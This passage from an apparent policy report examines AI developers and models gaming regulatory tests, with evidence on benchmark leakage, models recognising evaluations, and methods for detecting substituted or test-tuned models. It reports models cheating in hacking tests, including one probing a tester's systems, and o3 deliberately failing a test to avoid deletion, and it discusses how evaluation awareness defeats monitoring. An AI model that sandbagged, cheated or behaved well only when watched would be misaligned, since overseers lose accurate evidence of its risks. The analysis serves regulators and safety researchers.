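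Singh and colleagues also trained models on conversations from the site. As the share of these conversations in the training data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that this is weak evidence about a live site where people vote, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge. The objection is fair, but government evaluations often use fixed questions and automated graders too, so the experiment may be more relevant to them than to Arena.

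Arena has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The score remains preliminary until enough people have voted after release. Developers may still test several versions in private. An earlier Arena text, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let them choose a system prompt for the test, but the current rules no longer mention this.

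### Test questions in the training data

Leaked test questions are the next best evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* studied four base models, which have not yet been trained to hold conversations. Each model received a few solved examples and a question from a public test, and could keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers. None of those questions had appeared in its input.

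In this way ERNIE reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and even copied a spelling mistake from the original. A comparable model from DeepSeek reproduced 9 per cent. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. That correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of these questions anyway, but the model could hardly have written them out unless they were in its training data.

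The problem is not new. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) examined six older models and found signs of contamination in 13.8 per cent of sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test.

Hiding part of a test has not always protected it. Terminal-Bench sets programming tasks and checks the results against rules hidden from the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, by Schaeffer and Räuker, reports that Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, stated some of these rules as if they were its instructions in 23 per cent of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the range of notes for each of the four voices, which only the hidden test contained. A musician could guess sensible ranges, so this example proves little by itself. Guessing explains another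 result less well. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model still followed the old rule.

Small changes to familiar tasks also lower scores. When researchers modified 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. Some of the modified tasks may have been harder, but drops of this size suggest that part of each model's original score came from familiarity with the tasks.

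None of this proves that the developers did it on purpose, since a company that collects text from much of the internet can easily pick up test questions by accident. Either way, a regulator can no longer use the score to judge how the model handles new problems. Government tests have the same weakness, because some of the hacking puzzles that the American and British institutes have used are public.

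### Political answers that follow national rules

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) summarises several studies of models whose answers on political topics vary with the language or the subject. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models in Chinese and English, and found that refusal rates for the models from China differed by more than 30 percentage points between the two languages. Qiu and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model 646 politically sensitive prompts and found that its final answers left out or rephrased sensitive content that appeared in its written reasoning. Noels and colleagues compared how 14 models described political figures and found that the American model Claude, the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan and the Russian model YandexGPT were more likely to leave information out quietly than to refuse openly.

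These studies show that models can reflect national rules, but that is weak evidence of tuning to a test. China's government wants the models to avoid producing certain content, and users see the same restrictions as inspectors. Part of the difference between languages may also come from the training data, because Chinese text on the internet has already been censored.

### No known case involving a government's safety test

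There is no publicly documented case of a developer tuning a model to a government's safety test. None of the 30 cases that Ferrara collected involves such a test. The Llama 4 affair concerned a commercial leaderboard, and the leaked questions came from public benchmarks that researchers and companies use to compare models.

One explanation is that developers have had little reason to tune models to these tests, because few of the tests have had legal consequences and Chinese providers can write easy questions instead.

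The other explanation is that outsiders could hardly have noticed a case. Researchers could check Volkswagen's cars on the road against a published limit and a published test. Anyone can use a released AI model, but outsiders rarely have the government's test questions, its detailed results or the version it tested. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Is "defeat device" the right term?

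Ferrara argues that AI systems can contain defeat devices much like those in cars. In Ferrara's account, a defeat device has a detector that responds to signs of a test, a concealed switch that changes the model's behaviour, and a resulting gap between test and ordinary use that helps the model pass. The model may perform better or worse in the test than in ordinary use. Hiding a dangerous ability counts, for example, because the low score may get the model approved. The definition excludes a filter that openly refuses harmful requests, because nobody conceals it, and a model that merely copes badly with unfamiliar questions, because it has no detector.

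The definition applies regardless of intent, whether an engineer built the device or it emerged during training. Ferrara classes 11 of the 30 cases as engineered and 19 as emergent.

Llama 4 is one of Ferrara's main examples, but it fits only partly. There was a real gap between the tested and released versions, but it arose because Meta chose which version to submit, not because the model detected that it was being tested. Meta had also labelled the submitted version experimental, so it is debatable how far the company concealed the switch. Meta's submission is closer to the special pre-series parts that carmakers fitted for official tests than to Volkswagen's software.

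Leaked test questions are a worse fit, even though Ferrara includes them. A model that has memorised an answer will give it to anyone who asks the question, so it does not change its behaviour when tested. The test happens to cover the questions the model answers best, as with a diesel whose exhaust cleaning works fully only at laboratory temperatures. The political restrictions fit worst, because a topic or a language triggers them, not a test.

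Ferrara hopes the term will bring the legal tools developed for cars, such as comparing laboratory results with results on the road. But car law's definitions cover design elements, which somebody has to put there. Ferrara leaves open whether a developer should be liable for a switch that nobody designed.

The concept of a defeat device is most useful for models that recognise a test and then behave differently. Under Ferrara's definition, a model that recognises tests but behaves the same has no defeat device. An experiment in the journal version of *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* shows that recognising a test and changing behaviour are separate steps. All eight models could tell tests from ordinary use well above chance, but their behaviour changed unevenly. They shifted their style and tended to agree with the user's apparent opinions, but did not openly discriminate between demographic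 groups.

### How a model can learn to recognise tests

A system can come to behave better in tests without anybody planning it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wilke and others bred simulated organisms in a computer. To avoid organisms that multiplied quickly, the experimenters measured reproduction rates in special test periods and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly during the tests and quickly the rest of the time. They did this without understanding anything, because selection favoured any organism that behaved this way.

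Ferrara suggests that language models can pick up the habit in a similar way. Their training text includes many descriptions of tests and monitoring, and later training rewards the answers that graders like. Developers also keep the models that do well on benchmarks.

Recent models recognise tests quite reliably. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

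Models that recognise a test sometimes do worse on it and sometimes behave better. In a 2025 experiment that O'Brien describes, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. Claude 3.7 started to do the same in a biology test where a high score would supposedly prevent its release, but then reasoned that somebody was probably testing its ethics and gave the correct answers. Researchers had given both models a reason to fail, so these cases show what can happen but not how often.

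Safety tests can become much less informative if a model recognises them. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a tester who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a coding model is malicious, and assumes that a malicious model would insert a security flaw in 1 per cent of tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is malicious falls below 1 in 20,000, because a malicious model would almost certainly have inserted at least one flaw. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a malicious model recognised 80 per cent of the tests and behaved well in those, only the other 200 would provide any evidence, and the chance would fall only to about 12 per cent. If it recognised every test, the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

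### Cheating in tests

Models also cheat in tests. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for this, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if the rules forbid it or it lies outside the task. Without being prompted to, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target and probed the testing software for the answer.

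AISI had set up one of the tests incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside website to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models did not cheat more often overall. AISI concludes that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

Cheating usually raises a model's score. In a test of dangerous abilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, the opposite of what a developer who fears regulation would want. Cheating is a bigger problem where a high score counts in the model's favour, such as in a test of whether it can do reliable security work. NIST, the parent body of the American testing centre, adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. It also argues that a score is misleading whenever a model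 succeeds in a way the evaluator did not intend, whatever the model's intentions. For example, when the testing company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many test questions, models' performance fell by about 15 per cent.

Asking the models is not a reliable way to detect cheating. Even when asked, they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI's staff therefore read the records behind every result they publish, and say that to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in these figures. This takes time, which testers often lack. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

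### Could a model recognise one country's test?

Studies suggest that the format of a test can change a model's answers. Ferrara cites Törnberg and Schimmel, who gave six models a prompt of the kind researchers commonly use to measure political bias. The models inferred that they were talking to a researcher in 94 per cent of cases, and their political positions moved 28 to 62 percentage points towards the positions they attributed to the researcher. Xiong and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use, which reduced deceptive answers by about a quarter.

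A government's test might be even easier to recognise. China's list of risks and the British institute's testing software are public. Few ordinary users ask a model to find a hidden flag, and translated questions can read oddly. If test records or sample questions appear online, developers may include them in training data, and later models could learn to recognise both a test and who is running it.

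This last step is an inference, because no published study shows a model that can tell one government's test from another's and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The model would also have to learn that the two governments want different answers. That seems most likely on political questions, where Chinese and American testers can mark the same answer in opposite ways. But different results on the two tests would not prove that a model had done this. The tests would probably be in different languages, and some models already answer political questions differently in Chinese and English when nobody is testing them.

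## Do several different tests make tuning more likely or less likely?

When governments test for different things, a developer can build one model that passes every test or a separate version for each country. A single model would be safer than any one government requires, while each separate version would be tuned to its country's test. An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

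### Ten hazards and three regulators

Suppose an AI model could cause harm in ten areas, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its developer sells it in three regions of equal size. A safeguard for one area also blocks some harmless requests, which makes the model one unit less useful in each region where the safeguard is active. The developer wants to pass the tests while losing as little usefulness as possible.

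If all three regulators use the same published test of four areas, the developer protects those four everywhere. This takes 4 × 3 = 12 units and leaves six areas unprotected.

Now suppose each regulator publishes its own test. Regulator A tests areas 1 to 4, B tests areas 4 to 7, and C tests areas 7 to 9 and area 1. Together they test nine areas. A developer that can offer only one version worldwide must protect all nine, which takes 9 × 3 = 27 units. Users in every region have nine safeguards, although no regulator asked for more than four.

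If the developer can switch safeguards on and off by region, each region gets only the four safeguards that its own regulator tests. The cost falls to 12 units, so switching is worthwhile if the switching itself costs less than 15 units. The developer might also stop at two versions, one with seven safeguards for regions A and B and one with four for region C. These would cost 18 units in total, so the second version saves 9 units and a third would save only 6 more. The second version would save more if region C's test had less in common with the other two, as is the case with China's test and Western ones.

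Different published tests therefore protect users better than a common test of the same size only if varying the product is expensive. If it is cheap, users get four safeguards under either arrangement, but with different tests their own regulator chooses which four.

### How expensive is a second version?

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) examines when companies apply one government's rules to everything they sell. Because the EU has a large market and strict rules, it often sets the world standard this way, which Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". The effect depends on products being hard to divide by market. Dow Chemical, for instance, made its entire production comply with EU chemicals law. If several regulators are each strictest on a different point, a company that cannot separate its markets may have to follow a combination stricter than any one of them requires, like the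 nine safeguards in the example. Carmakers can separate their markets, and fit different technology to meet different regional emission standards.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a second version costs more the earlier in development it has to diverge from the first. If a rule requires different training data, the company may have to train another model. A second version is much cheaper if the company can comply by adding a filter, switching off a feature or fine-tuning (giving a finished model some further training). Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot driving system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company also has to know where each customer is, but they expect that checking IP addresses will usually be enough.

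Many of the safeguards on frontier models are filters or instructions added after training, so switching between versions probably takes little engineering work. Testing and maintaining each version may take more work, and customers may object if they learn that people elsewhere have a safer one. The law can also prevent a company from limiting a change to one country. The European Commission, for example, rejected Apple's France-only update for the iPhone 12.

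The evidence on what companies do is mixed. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 2,973 companies, 47 per cent of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures were based outside the EU. Foreign companies are evidently paying attention to the Act, but a company can cite a law without changing what it sells elsewhere, and the analysts said the worldwide effect was "not yet broad-based". According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some American companies have responded to EU rules by making Europe-only versions of their products.

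### What if the developer cannot predict the test?

The three regulators could instead share one test and draw its four areas at random, in secret, after the developer has finished the model. A model with safeguards in nine of the ten areas would then pass 60 per cent of the time. With two areas unprotected, the chance of passing would be 6/10 × 5/9, or one third. Switching safeguards by region would no longer help, because the developer would not know which ones it could turn off without failing the test.

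Under the secret test, the developer protects either all ten areas or none, depending on how much it gains by passing. If passing is worth 50 units, protecting all ten costs 30 and leaves a profit of 20. Protecting nine costs 27 and brings in 30 on average, for a profit of only 3, so the developer protects all ten. If passing is worth 20 units, no number of safeguards is worth the cost, so the developer gives up on the test, although it would have paid 12 units to pass a published one.

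Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, found the same pattern in a model of speeding drivers. Suppose ten police officers each watch one mile of a 100-mile road and the fine is $50. If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine is $5 a mile, so a driver who gains $3 a mile from speeding obeys the limit everywhere, while one who gains $8 speeds everywhere. If the police announce their positions, both drivers slow down for those ten miles and speed on the other 90. Secrecy therefore works better than announcements unless drivers gain a lot from speeding.

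Lazear reached the same conclusion about tax audits and school exams. An authority should announce what it will check if it has few inspectors or if compliance is costly, and keep it secret if it has many inspectors or can impose heavy penalties. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) showed that an intermediate approach, using short, random periods of intense policing, can be part of the best strategy, and found support for this in Belgian traffic data.

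By this reasoning, a secret list of hazards suits a regulator that can keep a failing model out of a large market. A regulator without that power may achieve more by publishing its list, because developers can then guard against those hazards at a modest cost. It can still keep the test questions secret.

The timing of a test can be as predictable as its content. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only once every six days, on a known schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the days in between. This was mainly because pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the rules. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) warned that publishing such schedules gives polluters an opportunity to time their emissions, though its analysis did not show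 malicious behaviour at any specific site. An AI developer that runs its safeguards on its own servers could tighten them just as easily for a scheduled test.

### The price of secrecy

Bank regulators have argued for years about whether to keep the details of their stress tests secret. In a stress test, the regulator calculates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes a 2016 warning from Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that if banks knew the full calculation, they would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Every bank would then have an incentive to take the same risks that the test misses.

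Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, agree that disclosure leads to gaming, but they also find that under secrecy, banks may avoid socially useful investments because they do not know how the regulator will judge them and fear failing. The regulator can solve this by making the test easier, though in some circumstances it does better to disclose part of its method. An AI developer facing a secret test might similarly make its model refuse legitimate questions about medicine or computer security. In the example, ten safeguards reduce usefulness by 30 units, and some of them may prevent very little harm.

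In *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, Guynn doubts that gaming justifies secrecy, because much of it looks exactly like compliance. Someone who drives at 74.9 miles an hour where the limit is 75 is obeying the law. This argument is fair for a developer that protects the four areas on a published list, since it has done everything the regulator asked, but weaker for one that has trained its model on the test questions.

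### The hazard that nobody tests

No published test in the example covers area 10, so the developer leaves it unprotected. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how testing can even reduce the protection of such an area. They studied workers who divide their attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for instance, may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If an essential task can't be measured, the best contract may pay only a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would earn it by neglecting quality, which is harder to measure.

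An AI developer's safety team also has limited time. If it can handle five areas and faces no test, it can choose the five it considers most dangerous. A test of four areas leaves it one free choice, and a test of five leaves it none. The test improves on the team's own choices if the regulator knows more about which areas matter, but not if the worst hazard is one that nobody yet knows how to test. More national tests would leave fewer hazards untested, but would also leave the team even less time to work on those that remain.

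A duty to run evaluations and publish the results, with no pass mark, is the closest thing in AI regulation to a fixed wage. It gives developers less reason to concentrate on the tested areas, but also less reason to improve them.

The conclusion changes if work on one task makes another easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task is then more attractive. Safeguards may work this way, since a model trained to refuse help with nerve gas may also refuse help with explosives. Safeguards built to pass a test of four areas could then cover six or seven, and the developer could not easily remove the extra protection. But this is not guaranteed, since the refusals taught in the PsychoSafe study did not carry over to a different test.

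### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every safeguard costs the same. A filter that blocks detailed instructions for making a pathogen may inconvenience almost nobody. If safeguards cost a tenth of a unit each, switching would save only 1.5 units, and most developers would not bother. Developers are more likely to vary the safeguards that many paying customers dislike, such as those that block legitimate security research. They also want to avoid the lawsuits and damage to their reputation that a disaster could bring, so they may protect areas that no regulator tests.

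A single model can pass all three tests in the example, but it cannot satisfy governments that want opposite answers, as China and the United States do on some political questions. The developer must then make separate versions, even if that is expensive, or leave one of the markets.

The example also assumes that a safeguard works as well in use as it did in the test. In one scenario that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, an AI with harmful goals behaves well until it sees something that could only occur in real use. More tests would not expose it, whichever countries ran them. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that it is easy to treat results about a simple model as results about the world. The 15-unit threshold is invented, and only the direction of the effects is likely to carry over to real developers.

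### Arguments for different tests

Several different tests are more likely than one test to reveal a gap. A single secret test of four random areas misses one unprotected area 60 per cent of the time. If three regulators drew their areas independently, all three would miss it about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). The other two regulators benefit only if the one that finds the gap tells them, or if the developer has to fix it everywhere.

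Testers' mistakes in method also do less damage when other countries don't repeat them. In the first joint exercise of the AI safety institutes, the American and British institutes recorded higher maths scores than Singapore's, which revealed a fault in Singapore's set-up. If all three had used the same faulty software, they would have agreed on the wrong score.

Countries may also want to test different things because their languages, laws and values differ. For this reason, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends balancing standardised and customised evaluations. A common test tends to leave out whatever only one country cares about and anything its designers could not agree on.

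Governments can also learn from one another's experiments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, six of them bills in American states. It describes the states as test beds. Strict proposals such as a mandatory shutdown switch failed there, while more modest ones became law. Illinois has made outside evaluations compulsory, whereas California only asks developers to disclose whether they used any. Comparing the two states will reveal only a limited amount about safety, because people in both will mostly use the same models. An evaluation carried out for Illinois also benefits Californians, so there is no comparison group.

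### Arguments for a common test

If regulators all use the same test, a developer has no reason to switch. In the example, switching saves three units for every tested area beyond the four that each regulator tests. It saves 15 units when the three tests cover nine areas, 6 units when they cover six, and nothing when they are identical. Partial agreement therefore reduces the incentive to switch, but a developer with a single worldwide version would also have fewer areas to protect.

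Duplicate testing wastes skilled testers' time. The regulators in the example can run 12 area tests between them, but they cover only nine areas because they test three of them twice. If they divided the work, they could test all ten areas and have two tests to spare, whereas the common test at the start of the example covered only four areas. A developer would then have to protect all ten areas in every region. This would require the regulators to trust and act on one another's results.

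Developers would also save money. They have to answer each tester's questions, arrange access and explain the results, much as carmakers once had to test the same car several times. The OECD website's roadmap argues that standardised evaluations would lower these costs and help new companies enter the market. It gives no figures, and the saving may be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Time probably matters more, because some testers already get only days with a model before its release.

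Common methods also make results comparable, unlike many of the scores in the institutes' joint exercises.

However, a common test lets every developer tune to the same test and leaves every government unaware of the same problems. The EU's formula for plug-in hybrids assumed far too much electric driving, which distorted official emissions figures throughout the Union. A mistake in a worldwide AI test could be worse, because no country would have a different result to compare it with.

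Governments can get most of the benefits of harmonisation by sharing methods, records and results, and most of the benefits of diversity by asking different questions. They can do both by agreeing on how to run and report a test, dividing the hazard areas between them and each writing their own secret questions. Results would be somewhat less comparable, because two sets of questions are never equally difficult. This would still be better than a single published test, which developers could tune their models to, or separate published tests, which they could tune to one region at a time.

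### Will developers look for the most lenient regulator?

Critics of separate national rules often predict a race to the bottom, in which companies move to the most lenient country and other governments relax their rules to compete. Bradford argues that this can happen only if what is being regulated can move. A shipping company can choose which country's flag its ships sail under, but a company that wants European customers has to follow European consumer rules wherever it is based. Likewise, an American AI developer cannot avoid an EU test by moving to Singapore if the test covers every model sold in the EU.

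The danger is greater when countries recognise one another's approvals, as under the 1958 vehicle agreement, because a developer could go to the least careful authority. Accepting only one another's test results is less risky, but a developer could still choose the least demanding tester. A common test could therefore create the problem its supporters hope to prevent, unless there are also common checks on the testers.

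Developers can also put pressure on a government by withholding a model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but their data end before the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable. They also found no delayed or withheld public releases in the first five months of 2026.

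In the example, the developer has the most reason to withdraw from a region when it can offer only one version. With nine safeguards in three regions, it pays 27 units. If it left region C, it would need only seven safeguards in two regions, or 14 units. Serving region C therefore costs 13 units, mostly because of safeguards that C's regulator did not ask for or that apply in other regions. A separate version for C would cost only four units for safeguards, plus the cost of making it. A small country with an unusual test may therefore get a frontier model only if the developer is allowed to make a version for that country.

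## How can regulators detect and discourage tuning to their tests?

A good score can mislead a regulator if the model does well only on questions its developer prepared it for, or if users get a different model from the one the regulator tested. Regulators can check for the first problem by using new questions and for the second by comparing the tested model with the public one. Both checks can fail if the model can detect tests, since it may behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, whoever sends it.

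### Questions the developer has not seen

A regulator can write held-out questions without any special access to the model, but the questions may not stay secret for long, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question. Unless a rule like the one in the EU's Code of Practice keeps developers from storing test runs, the regulator should assume that the developer knows each question after its first use, and replace part of the test each time it runs the test.

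A regulator can also keep some questions public and others private. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) suggest this in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* for checking a model's identity, and it would suit safety tests too. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of 500 public questions acceptably but only 85 per cent of 500 private ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 percentage points. The private questions might be harder, so the regulator should also give both sets to older models whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If those models do equally well on both, the new model has probably learned the public set.

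If a regulator draws questions at random from a large bank and limits the number of attempts, a developer cannot prepare only for the few that will count. Varying the language and format of questions makes it harder to pass by memorising. It can also expose a model that relies on memorised answers, as when scores dropped after researchers modified familiar programming tasks. Prompts that resemble ordinary use are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. But rewording or translating a question may change what it measures. One Malay translation, for example, turned "forge" into a neutral word for copying.

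These changes make scores harder to compare from one year to the next. Exam boards face the same problem and repeat some old questions, called anchors, in each new exam. If a new model does no better than last year's on the anchors but scores five points higher overall, the new questions are probably easier. But the anchors are also the questions most likely to have leaked. If a model has memorised them, the new questions will look harder than they are, and a regulator that adjusts for that apparent difficulty will raise the model's score. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists protecting the integrity of evaluation data among the field's unsolved problems.

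### Is the public model the one that passed?

The French phone inspectors bought their samples in shops. Similarly, an AI regulator can open ordinary accounts, send the public model the same kinds of prompts as in the official test, and compare the results. It also needs continued access to the tested version, so the developer has to keep a copy running.

Suppose the tested version gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of prompts, and the regulator wants to find out whether the public version does so 5 per cent of the time. The number of prompts it must send to each version is:

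n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so two identical versions would cause a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap of this size, at 80 per cent. On average, the regulator would see about 12 harmful answers from the tested version and 29 from the public one.

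Smaller gaps need far more prompts:

| Harmful answers, tested version | Harmful answers, public version | Prompts to each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |
| 2% | 5% | about 585 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,820 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

This method therefore suits common failures better than rare ones, although a rare failure may do the most damage.

Comparing several countries also increases the risk of false alarms. If regulators in ten countries each run an independent comparison at 5 per cent significance, the chance that at least one will wrongly report a difference is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. They can reduce this to about 5 per cent by each using a significance level of 0.5 per cent, but each then needs about 990 prompts per version instead of 585.

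A regulator can also look for any difference between two models, harmful or not. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each on average. Their test counts how often two continuations of the same passage match at the same position. If one model's continuations match each other more often than they match the other model's, the two models probably differ. To find out how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester can repeatedly mix the two sets of continuations, split them at random and recalculate the gap.

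In simulations, the test had a median power of 77 per cent for detecting changes such as compressing the model. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different developer's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test cannot show whether a difference matters for safety, or whether it resulted from cost-cutting or a mistake.

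In one of their experiments, especially useful for detecting regional versions, they trained a Llama model further on computer code, and the test usually detected the change from how the model continued Wikipedia passages. If a developer retrains its model for one country, the difference may show up even on harmless prompts. The regulator would then not have to send hundreds of requests for nerve gas recipes, which might get its accounts blocked. A filter that acts only on certain topics would not show up on harmless prompts, so the regulator still has to send some prompts on those topics.

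Test accounts must also look ordinary. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public advertisement library. Reuters reported that Meta had monitored the terms Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the scams it found in Japan. The regulators then saw a cleaner platform than users did. The case involved an advertisement library rather than an AI model, but Meta was tuning to one country's regulator, and could do so because it could see what the regulators searched for. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend spreading test prompts over many accounts, locations and patterns of use. Several governments working together can do this more easily than one.

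### Honest updates and random answers

The tested and public versions of a model may differ for innocent reasons, because developers keep changing their models. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

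Dated version names do not guarantee a fixed model either. OpenAI used to attach to each answer a code meant to identify the set-up that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request from one American account for two months in 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names. The most stable name returned 37 different codes and the least stable 223, although four of the six names included a date and supposedly referred to a fixed version. The codes do not prove that the model's behaviour changed, since some may reflect different hardware, but a regulator cannot use them to confirm that it is using the model it approved.

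Researchers are trying to distinguish honest changes to a service from the secret substitution of another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test, tried on 143,955 answers from real services, that measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. An honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, but when a provider secretly uses another model for some requests, individual answers stand out. For AI agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which of several equivalent tools an agent chooses, and its test caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that AgentProv's test and earlier ones compare a service with the claimed model in only one set-up, so a provider that merely rewrites its system prompt may look as though it has switched models.

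Models also choose their words partly at random, so two samples from the same model can differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) allows for this by ranking each answer from the service among many answers from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if the provider shares its seed, the number that starts the random choices, an auditor with a copy of the model can repeat the calculation and expect almost the same text. Both methods require a copy of the model, and regulators rarely have one for leading commercial models.

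Regulators should treat a statistical difference as a reason to ask the developer for an explanation. A dated log of changes would make the explanation easier to check, because the regulator could see whether the difference appeared when the developer recorded an update.

### What outsiders cannot establish

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only questions and answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where a company shows the auditor a fair model and later replaces it with an unfair one. The new model gives the same answers to every question the auditor has already asked, so repeating the audit doesn't reveal the change.

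If a company's model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, an auditor can do no better than choosing questions at random, because the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to any other. This has been proved for simple models that answer yes or no, and for measures of whether they treat two groups equally. A language model's answers to similar questions are usually related, which helps the auditor. But a developer can add special rules for particular questions, and these need not follow any pattern.

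Chou and colleagues compared what auditors can detect with different kinds of access to simple predictive models. If a model is flexible enough, a company can edit its parameters to change one person's result without changing any other prediction the model is scored on. An auditor who can only query the model will not detect the edit, but one who has the training code and data can. If the company instead trains many models and keeps the most convenient one, the auditor also needs a plan, registered in advance, that states which models the company would train and how it would choose between them. An AI developer could register how many versions it will test and which one it will submit, but the plan would be of little use if the developer could secretly train more versions.

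### Hiding the audit in a larger set

A company that knows which questions belong to an audit can improve its result by changing very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unequal treatment by changing two decisions. Their 2026 protocol, the oblivious audit, prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor will use.

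The company and the auditor first agree on a large set of questions, for example 2,000. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment, which would reveal any later change to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers using private information retrieval, which prevents the company from learning which ones the auditor looked up. A company that wanted to cheat would therefore have to falsify answers throughout the larger set to be reasonably sure of passing.

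The auditor also includes canaries, which are questions whose honest answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them earlier through an ordinary account. If the company changes the answer to a canary, the auditor catches it. In an example based on records of criminal defendants, a company that wanted to hide half of its racial disparity would have to change 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the company rises from 68 to 90 per cent. The method helps much less when one group is small. In a set of social media posts where the smallest group made up 8 per cent, the chance rises only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

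These percentages come from formulas applied to real data, not from attempts by companies to cheat. The protocol assumes that a regulator can force the company to take part, that the large set resembles actual use, and that the company recognises few of the canaries. The experiments used models that sort people or posts into categories, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so an answer that does not match a canary would not by itself prove deception.

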